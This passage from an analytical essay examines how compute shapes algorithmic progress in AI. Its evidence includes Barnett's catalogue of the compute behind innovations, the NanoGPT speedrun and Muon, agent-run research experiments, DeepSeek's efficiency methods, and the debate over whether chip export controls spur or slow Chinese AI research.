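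The case for large experiments is strongest where small models produce no measurable result. Reinforcement learning, for example, can't start if the model never succeeds at the task. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning did little for small models or levelled off early, but describes the evidence as inconclusive. No one has published a curve of reinforcement learning's multiplier against compute like the one for the Transformer. Since reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since 2024, the pretraining results may be a poor guide to the experiments that labs most need today.

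### Progress without new ideas

Compute growth can produce measured progress through arithmetic alone. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, bigger Transformers look increasingly efficient relative to LSTMs even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each using more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which the team gives them a constant twofold gain.

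In the historical estimates, part of the progress that researchers attribute to the passage of time may come from applying a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. If so, a lab that bought more chips for its final training run would get more from ideas it already had, even if it discovered nothing new in its experiments. Such progress is therefore not evidence that more experiment compute speeds up discovery. A freeze on the size of training runs would slow measured progress even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

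### If most improvements depend on scale

Forethought describes one way larger experiments could still help researchers find ideas. If an improvement's multiplier grows with compute, it stands out more clearly in a larger test. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. Less skilled researchers could then find improvements that once took unusual judgement, so compute would partly replace talent. A lab with small experiments might still make the same discoveries by taking more care.

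Discovering an idea late would also do less harm, because a scale-dependent improvement gives a larger benefit by the time somebody finds it. Larger runs might also allow new kinds of improvement that don't work at all in smaller ones.

Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the progress at that scale came from the Transformer. This suggests that algorithmic progress would slow down a lot if compute stopped growing. But if each level of compute has its own set of possible improvements, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain at the level where growth stops. There could be more than at earlier levels, and researchers with a fixed supply of chips might keep finding them for a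 long time.

Governments that want to slow AI face the same uncertainty. Forethought argues that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied, so governments would have less need to restrict research too. Restricting research while training runs keep growing would work less well, because larger runs would make new ideas easier to find.

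## The compute behind individual inventions

A scaling curve can show how much an invention helps at each model size, but not how much compute its inventors needed to find it. Researchers have to work that out separately for each invention by adding up the compute used in the experiments behind it.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could do. This is a separate measure because some inventions need many chips but only for a short time.

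Nine of the 36 inventions took almost no operations. Nearly all of these do the same calculation faster, so the trained model would be the same and a few steps on real hardware are enough to check the speed. One of them, PTD-P, splits the training of a single model across many chips. Its inventors needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s, but only briefly.

For the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

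The compute used in the largest training runs grew even faster, four- to fivefold a year. Relative to those runs, the compute used in the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by 37% to 49% a year. This supports Tom Davidson's suggestion that researchers can learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a lab's compute. The support is only mild, because researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, and the totals don't show how much compute they needed.

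Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### One cheap invention and one expensive one

The Transformer is among the entries that took the least compute. In 2017, the best translation models read text in order, as an LSTM does, and used a mechanism called attention to look back at particular words. A team at Google removed the part that read in order and kept the attention. It showed that the new design translated English into German and French better than earlier models, then retrained it with one component changed at a time to see which components mattered. Barnett estimates that all of this took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,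 on one machine with eight P100 chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do the same work in 28 hours.

Multi-token prediction required the most compute of any entry, at almost 10,000 times as much. In 2024, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one, and compared them with ordinary models at six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest multi-token models were worse at programming than ordinary models of the same size, but the largest solved 12% more problems on one test and 17% more on another.

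At the same 40% of top speed, the experiments would take about 270,000 H100-hours, nearly a tenth of the chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final run. A team with eight H100s would have needed almost four years. DeepSeek then used about half as much compute again to test its own version. A team trying to save compute might have stopped once the trend across sizes was clear, but a team that could train only the smallest models would probably have dropped the idea.

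### Which way the flaws push

The finding that half the innovations needed little compute depends heavily on old ones. GPT-2's training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. None of the eight innovations from 2024 stayed within that amount, and seven used more than 30 times as much. Nine innovations took almost no operations, so they would fit under any similar limit. Of the 27 that needed training runs, only 12 stayed within GPT-2's total.

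The result for eight H100s is weaker because 13 of the 36 entries have no hardware figure. Those 13 include all eight entries from 2024 and most of the highest-compute entries. Both gaps make compute look less important than it has recently been.

Barnett also counts every innovation equally, however much it helped. Weighting innovations by their contribution would give more weight to those that took little compute to develop, at least for the years up to 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer contributed far more than the Chinchilla scaling laws, which took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop.

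The compute figures are too low because papers seldom report all the failed attempts, and the totals leave out earlier work that an invention built on and later work that confirmed it in bigger models. Barnett points out that the figures are a lower bound on what researchers used but not on what they needed, since a team short of chips would run smaller tests and stop the bad ones sooner. The catalogue also omits whatever closed labs have kept secret. Those labs run the largest experiments, so their inventions may well have taken more compute.

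The direction of any bias from the lack of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Barnett notes that post-training used to take much less compute than pretraining, so inventing new methods for it may also have taken less. That assumption has become less safe as labs have put more compute into reinforcement learning. Such experiments need a capable starting model, but this is less of an obstacle now that researchers can download a good one for free.

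If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects that the median innovation requiring training runs will take 10²⁴ FLOPs, and that the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could afford that. OpenAI could give that much hardware to each of a hundred projects using about 6% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A typical published invention therefore takes a small share of a frontier lab's compute. The number of failures per success matters more, but papers contain almost no information about it.

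### A contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better view of the search, because its contributors work in public and some have described what they tried. They compete to find the fastest way to train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contributors may change the model, the optimiser and the code, but not the data, and they must repeat the run often enough to rule out luck.

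Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set the starting point with a 45-minute run. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. In June, Wang (2026) announced a time of 77.34 seconds, which came from Recursive's work on using AI to improve AI.

| Date | Training time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
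| May 2024 | 45 minutes | starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | the Muon optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | newer Transformer components |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | several changes, ending with a faster library for attention |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | many small changes |
| About October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | cleaner batches of text, attention that reaches further back as training goes on |
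| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | new forms of attention, faster low-level code |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | AI-driven work by Recursive |

METR used Claude Code to help classify each record by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Of the total 31-fold speedup, shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21-fold. Because speedups multiply, the deep ideas and the one breakthrough, Muon, contributed only about 1.5-fold.

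Ideas that contributors imported from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted gave 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. Muon's first record accounts for 1.26-fold of that last figure, so all the other inventions together gave about 1.3-fold. Most of the overall speedup is therefore evidence that people can use little compute to apply discoveries that others made, sometimes with far more compute.

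Inventions became more common once the contributors had caught up with published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented, though a random sample of recent human records would get similar ratings. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much compute the agents used, how many of their attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

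METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates published in August, counts five records credited to AI and finds no clear acceleration. There was little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress afterwards. Uncredited AI help might explain some of the change.

### What it takes to set a record

In July, METR (2026) published interviews with two contributors who had set 25 records between them. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and the only one that worked cut the training time by 3.1%.

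Each contributor had used only about $3,000 to $4,000 of chip time. For the contributor with 18 records, that is about $170 per record. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-minute run on eight chips costs 80 cents, so each record took the equivalent of roughly 200 full runs. A paper that reported only the winning run would understate the compute behind it by a factor of about 200.

One researcher told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Compute is unlikely to be the bottleneck when a trial costs less than a dollar. But a near-frontier experiment can cost millions of dollars, so a lab can't run 30 of them in a few weeks.

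However, the contributors did not run out of ideas. METR estimates that each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, and that this hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That puts *β*, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find in the growth model for ideas, close to zero, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Most of the effort estimates also come from an AI model that read the code changes, and its estimates matched the contributors' own only weakly.

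The contributors did not need much experience either. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by someone who had worked on language models for six months, alongside a job unrelated to AI, and came up with most of the changes behind that 20%. The writer first tried to predict which ideas would work, but found it more productive to test anything plausible and then think hard about the result. Many of the best ideas came from studying the model's behaviour rather than from papers, which other contributors had already read.

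This is good evidence that trials that use little compute can teach research judgement to people who have never worked at a frontier lab. But the writer expects the labs to be well ahead, so they may already know about some of these discoveries.

### How Muon reached the frontier

Muon, an optimiser, is the best-documented case of an invention that began in small experiments and spread. An ordinary optimiser may change a layer's parameters a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon makes the sizes of these changes nearly equal. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, worked out many of Muon's details in an even smaller contest, in which people train an image-recognition model in a few seconds.

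The exact calculation would have been too slow to be useful, but Jeremy Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of a paper that suggested a quick way to approximate it. Jordan then found by experiment that an even rougher approximation worked just as well. Both a good theoretical idea and many trials were necessary, and neither took much compute.

Jordan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check whether the speedrun's methods would carry over to a larger model. It matched GPT-2 for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, 2.5 times as much. The same methods had cut the small model's training time about 3.5-fold. Cost and training time aren't quite the same measure, but most of the gain seems to have carried over. Jordan concedes that some of the other winning tricks probably won't scale.

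Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then adapted Muon for large runs. One of its changes lets developers reuse settings they tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, now offers that change as an option. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than a million times as much as one run in the speedrun. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), all the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 whose developers disclosed the training recipe have used Muon.

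No other idea from the contest has a comparable record. Karpathy, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), credits the contest with many of the improvements in nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply. These improvements helped him train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. But his model is still small by today's standards. Closed labs may have adopted more of the contest's ideas without saying so.

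### Many trials and good judgement

Experiments with AI agents show what happens when trials are plentiful but good ideas are scarce. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest. In this version, people may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the aim is to use the fewest training steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60, mostly by combining and tuning ideas that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

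A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, comes closer to holding compute fixed while varying the researcher's skill. The company gave 18 models eight chips each and no internet access, and made 153 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the latest human record. No model invented a fundamentally new method, and most had similar ideas.

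The difference lay in how they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced themselves, while stronger ones repeated doubtful tests and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Comparing the models after equal numbers of experiments hardly changed their ranking. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the company reported each model's best, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss.

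Human skill is harder to isolate. By METR's count, ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup. Talent may explain part of that concentration, but some contributors also put in far more hours than others, and those who came early could take the large, easy gains from published research.

The cases suggest that most new ideas come from skilled people running small experiments. Extra chips add little at that stage once a researcher can test an idea in minutes. They matter more for testing whether an idea like Muon still works in a model thousands of times larger, and they matter most for an idea like multi-token prediction, which researchers would have rejected based on results from small models. The catalogue's recent entries suggest that tests that need a lot of compute have become more common, though the papers can't show how many of those tests were necessary.

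## Whether a shortage of compute spurs efficient algorithms

The speedrun shows that people can invent things with very few chips. A stronger claim is that they invent more because they have few chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that the best AI researchers, "because they are limited in compute, also come up with extremely smart algorithms". *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) quotes him and adds that Chinese developers had to make their models more efficient because American export rules bar them from buying the best chips. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) argues that the rules may be speeding up China's progress. Huang has a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China.

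The claim that a shortage of compute shifts research toward efficiency is different from the claim that it speeds up research overall. Suppose a lab makes ten improvements a year, four of which save compute, and then loses half its chips. If it now makes eight a year, six of which save compute, the shortage has shifted its research toward efficient methods but slowed the research as a whole. If it makes twelve, the shortage has raised the pace. A story about clever engineering at a lab with little compute is consistent with both outcomes, so it can't show which one occurred.

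### Scarcity and invention in economics

The idea that scarcity directs invention, called induced innovation, goes back to John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially to invention that saves the input that has become expensive. Later economists objected that a firm gains as much from saving a dollar's worth of a cheap input as a dollar's worth of an expensive one, so it isn't obvious why prices should steer invention.

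Daron Acemoglu worked out when they do in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Scarcity makes an input expensive, so stretching each unit of it is worth more. But there are also fewer units to stretch, which makes the invention less valuable. For AI, one input is compute (*C*), and the other (*X*) is everything else that goes into a model, such as data and engineers' work. In the long run,

$$\frac{A_C}{A_X} \propto \left(\frac{C}{X}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

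where *A_C* is the productivity of compute, which corresponds to the accumulated compute multiplier, and *A_X* is the productivity of the other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 0.5, halving compute relative to the other inputs eventually raises the relative productivity of compute by 41%. If *σ* is 2, it cuts it in half, because inventors concentrate on the inputs they have plenty of. This *σ* describes how inputs combine in a finished model, not in research, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

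The formula covers only the direction of innovation. Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) addresses its pace. Scarcity of an input speeds up invention if new technology makes an extra unit of that input less valuable, and slows it down if new technology makes the extra unit more valuable. AI looks more like the second case, because labs that find a compute multiplier tend to want more chips.

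The best-known measurement comes from David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, including solar power and the recovery of waste heat. The long-run elasticity of these technologies' share of all patents with respect to energy prices was 0.35, so doubling prices would raise that share by about 28%. More than half of the effect occurred within five years. But the share can rise even if the total number of patents doesn't, so Popp's result is also about the direction of innovation, not necessarily its amount.

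Popp's elasticity may not apply to AI, but it gives a rough sense of the effect's size. In the Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, a fivefold cut in compute slows research 2.24-fold and makes compute five times as valuable relative to researchers. With Popp's elasticity, the share of research aimed at saving compute would rise 1.8-fold. The lab would still do about a fifth less of that research, because it would do so much less research overall. If compute and researchers were strong complements, with a *ρ* of −1, the increase in share would roughly offset the overall slowdown. But some efficiency work, such as writing faster code, needs few experiments, so the cut might hardly slow it.

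### How DeepSeek saved memory, arithmetic and bandwidth

DeepSeek, a lab owned by a Chinese hedge fund, is the main case for the scarcity argument. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second on the H800, compared with 900 on the H100. The H800 is also slower at a very precise kind of arithmetic that AI training doesn't need. DeepSeek was short of chips as well as bandwidth. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but what the paper calls "policy and regulatory constraints" kept DeepSeek to just over 2,000.

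V3's first important saving is in memory. When a language model writes, each new token draws on all the tokens before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip keeps a cache of numbers for every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores only a short, compressed list of numbers for each token and expands it when needed. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This helps most when the model serves customers or attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, and it does little to make pretraining cheaper.

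The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a small component called a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs, because Llama uses all its parameters for every token. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's score slightly after a step in which it got too many tokens, and raises it after a step in which it got too few.

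DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the H800 chip can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But they cover such a narrow range that one unusually large value can push the small values around it to zero. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so a large value affected only its own block. The H800 also rounds too heavily when it adds long lists of products, and in one test the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products.

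The last group of methods reduces delays from communication. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many machines, so tokens must travel between machines to reach them. In V3, moving the data would have taken about as long as computing with it. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, splits each batch into pieces and moves the data for one piece while the chip works on another, which hides nearly all the delay. The router also limits each token to experts in at most four machines, so the token crosses the slower network between machines no more than four times, and the faster links inside each machine pass it to the right chips. DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual layers across several chips during training, because that requires heavy traffic over the links that Nvidia had slowed down.

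| Method | What it saves | Whether it answers a limit of the H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | memory, mostly when the model writes | no |
| Mixture-of-experts | arithmetic | no, and it adds traffic between chips |
| 8-bit training | arithmetic time and memory | no |
| DualPipe | time spent waiting for data | partly |
| At most four machines per token | traffic between machines | partly |
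| No layers split across chips in training | traffic within machines | yes |

Zhao and colleagues present the last three as responses to the H800, but only the last one clearly is. Export rules slowed the links inside each machine, not the network between machines, so the four-machine limit would also be useful with H100s. The biggest savings in the table may be responses to having few chips, but they would help any lab, whatever chips it has and however many.

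### What V3's price leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that V3's official training cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. This is the best-known number in the scarcity argument, and it helped set off a sell-off in American technology shares in January 2025. The report states that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so it leaves out all experiment compute.

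Some of the excluded experiments were large. Before using 8-bit numbers in V3, DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training in models of 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.25%. If the larger model used 21 billion parameters per token, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, each run took about 4% of V3's pretraining compute, and the 8-bit and 16-bit runs together took about 8%. By DeepSeek's standards this was a near-frontier experiment to test a single method for saving compute. A lab with far fewer chips might not have risked using 8-bit training in its main run.

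DeepSeek probably had many more chips than V3's cluster contained. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that this was a third to a half of what the major American labs had. In a year, that many chips would provide more than 150 times the chip-hours of V3's final run. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already stockpiling chips and talking about a 10,000-chip cluster when his business partners thought only giants like Alibaba could build one. DeepSeek was short of chips compared with OpenAI, but not compared with most of the world's labs. If scarcity by itself produced inventions, universities and small start-ups should have a better record than DeepSeek.

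### Chinese models in 2026

DeepSeek continued in the same direction with V4, which it previewed in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and can handle a million tokens of text at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on it, describes two further ways to shrink the cache. Some layers merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and use only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

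V4 handles bandwidth differently, dropping the four-machine limit and relying on a finer schedule that processes the experts in small groups so that communication and computation overlap. With this schedule, the model runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without it, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning attempts. DeepSeek tested the schedule on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Within two years, the lab had abandoned one workaround and developed another into a method that works on different hardware.

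Other Chinese labs have also worked on more efficient attention. In 2025 Moonshot published Kimi Linear, in which three out of four layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, which cuts the cache by up to 75%. Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar design in Qwen3-Next, which matched an older Qwen model for less than a tenth of the training cost, and again in its 2026 Qwen3.5 models. Both designs build on Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. V3's multi-token prediction came from Meta, and V4's optimiser, Muon, came from the speedrun. Labs with few chips have been very good at improving and combining ideas, but many of those ideas came from people with more chips or from small experiments that anyone could run.

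Despite its efficiency, V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months, according to DeepSeek's own report. Its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb, three times as much as V3's. Over the same 16 months, the largest training runs would have grown six- to ninefold if they grew four- to fivefold a year.

There are many signs that chips remained scarce at DeepSeek. At launch, V4-Pro cost about 12 times as much per output token as the smaller V4-Flash, although it uses only about four times as many parameters per token. Baptista reports that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for part of V4-Flash's training but did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In August, DeepSeek (2026) introduced prices that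 are 50% lower outside peak hours, and in November users of its free chatbot ran into limits.

Chinese labs seem to have responded to the shortage partly by turning away from new models. Caixin's analysis of labs with limited compute, *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), reports that new models are arriving more slowly and that several companies now look for growth in applications and the software around their models. The main complaint in 宋's *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (2026) is that DeepSeek had released no new Pro flagship nearly seven months after V4. Its V4.1 Flash ranked 14th on one index in October, whereas its R1 model had come second on an earlier index from the same publisher in January 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because Flash is DeepSeek's small model. Economic theory doesn't rule out a shift like this, in which a lab short of compute does less research on models and more on products,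 but the shift does nothing to make algorithms more efficient.

### What Chinese lab leaders say about chips

The people running these labs generally describe the shortage as a burden. According to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), Liang told investors in July 2026 that Chinese AI was 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (TechNews, 2026) reports that he also said DeepSeek's compute could support only models of around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant parameters used per token, since V4-Flash uses 13 billion, but V4-Pro is too large to fit his remark even by that measure.

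In The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang says training will fix the shortage of AI talent within two or three years. He was asking investors for money, and money can buy chips, so he had a reason to emphasise them. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek wanted outside money to stop rivals from poaching its researchers, which also counts against Liang's claim about talent.

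Liang had earlier made a statement that is harder to explain as a sales pitch. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. American chip controls had by then been in force for almost two years, so Chinese labs had strong reason to economise. If Liang was right, scarcity had not yet made their methods more efficient than those of rivals with more compute.

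Justin Lin, then Qwen's technical lead, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could put an enormous amount of compute into research for its next generation of models, while serving customers used up most of what his team had. On his account, the shortage mainly limits experiments, because serving customers takes priority. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

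None of these people has seen their own lab with plenty of chips, so they can't know what they would have invented. A shortage can also be both unpleasant and useful. But the strongest statements of the scarcity argument come from a chip seller and outside commentators, and the people who work under the shortage disagree.

### Whether V3 beat the trend

A Chinese model that was more efficient than expected from the general trend would be better evidence for an effect on pace, but Amodei argues that V3 was not. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so on that trend V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

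At $5.6 million, V3 therefore beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million. But the fourfold rate is Amodei's guess. At the rate of 2.7-fold a year that Ho et al. estimated, the threshold falls to about $30 million. Amodei's figure for Sonnet is too vague to tell which case applies, and the twofold difference in quality is his own judgement of a competitor. He also had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because he wrote the essay to defend export controls.

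He credits DeepSeek with real innovations, particularly in handling the cache and in taking mixture-of-experts further than before, but he disputes that they went beyond the normal rate of progress. Even if he is right, staying on the trend with fewer chips is impressive. Either chips matter less than people think, or DeepSeek's staff were unusually good, or scarcity made them just inventive enough to make up for the experiments they couldn't run. V3's cost doesn't show which of these is true.

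Richer labs may also have already been using similar methods and kept them secret. DeepSeek publishes its designs in detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost nothing about theirs, so outsiders see far more of DeepSeek's savings than of the other labs'. Amodei writes only that American labs would adopt DeepSeek's innovations to the extent that they hadn't already discovered them. The number of efficiency methods a lab publishes therefore depends partly on its openness, and any correlation between having few chips and publishing such methods probably overstates the effect of scarcity.

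### The dispute over distillation

American officials have a different explanation for how Chinese labs do so much with so little compute. They say the labs train their models on the outputs of American ones. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American technology. China's foreign ministry called this "groundless". In September, American authorities publicly made the same accusation against Chinese companies.

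The most detailed evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which draws on more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In another case, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's models to generate training material for small Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this method appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

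An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

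The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of any model's performance comes from it. Distillation also can't explain everything DeepSeek did. Copying a model's answers doesn't make a cache smaller or hide communication delays, and anyone can check those savings because DeepSeek has published the methods and the models. Distillation does make a high benchmark score from a cheap training run weaker evidence of efficiency, because some of the compute behind that score may have been used in an American data centre, on the model being copied.

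Labs short of compute also turn to distillation, which replaces invention with borrowing from other labs' models. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other labs' breakthroughs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now borrow as well, building products on Chinese open models.

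### Why rich labs economise too

An invention that saves a tenth of a lab's compute is worth more when the lab has more compute, which is the second force in Acemoglu's theory. This counts against the scarcity argument's assumption that a lab with plenty of chips has little reason to save compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. A method that cut this cost by 10% would have saved $270 million, almost 50 times the published cost of training V3.

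Rich labs also run short of compute. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited use because they couldn't meet demand. A lab can use chips freed by a better algorithm to serve paying customers or do more research, so it has good reason to free them. Its incentive to do so depends on how valuable another chip would be, rather than how many it already owns.

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $25 at Anthropic and $30 at OpenAI. This gap doesn't show which labs are more efficient, because prices include profit margins and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how large their models are. Better methods may explain part of the gap, but the best models probably also cost more because they face less competition.

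### A comparison that could show an effect on pace

To show that scarcity changes the pace of research, someone would have to compare similar labs before and after some of them unexpectedly lost chips. The comparison would have to measure each lab's algorithmic progress the same way, exclude distilled data, and count improvements of every kind. If it counted only compute-saving methods, a lab that had just shifted its effort toward them would appear to have sped up.

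No published study isolates the effect of a compute shortage on algorithmic efficiency. Mertens and colleagues' comparison of developers comes closest, and it found a large efficiency advantage for one small Chinese company, 01.AI. But the labs it compares also differ in talent, openness and the use of distillation, and it doesn't follow them through a change in chip supply. DeepSeek can't be compared before and after the first American chip export controls either, because it was founded in 2023, after they took effect.

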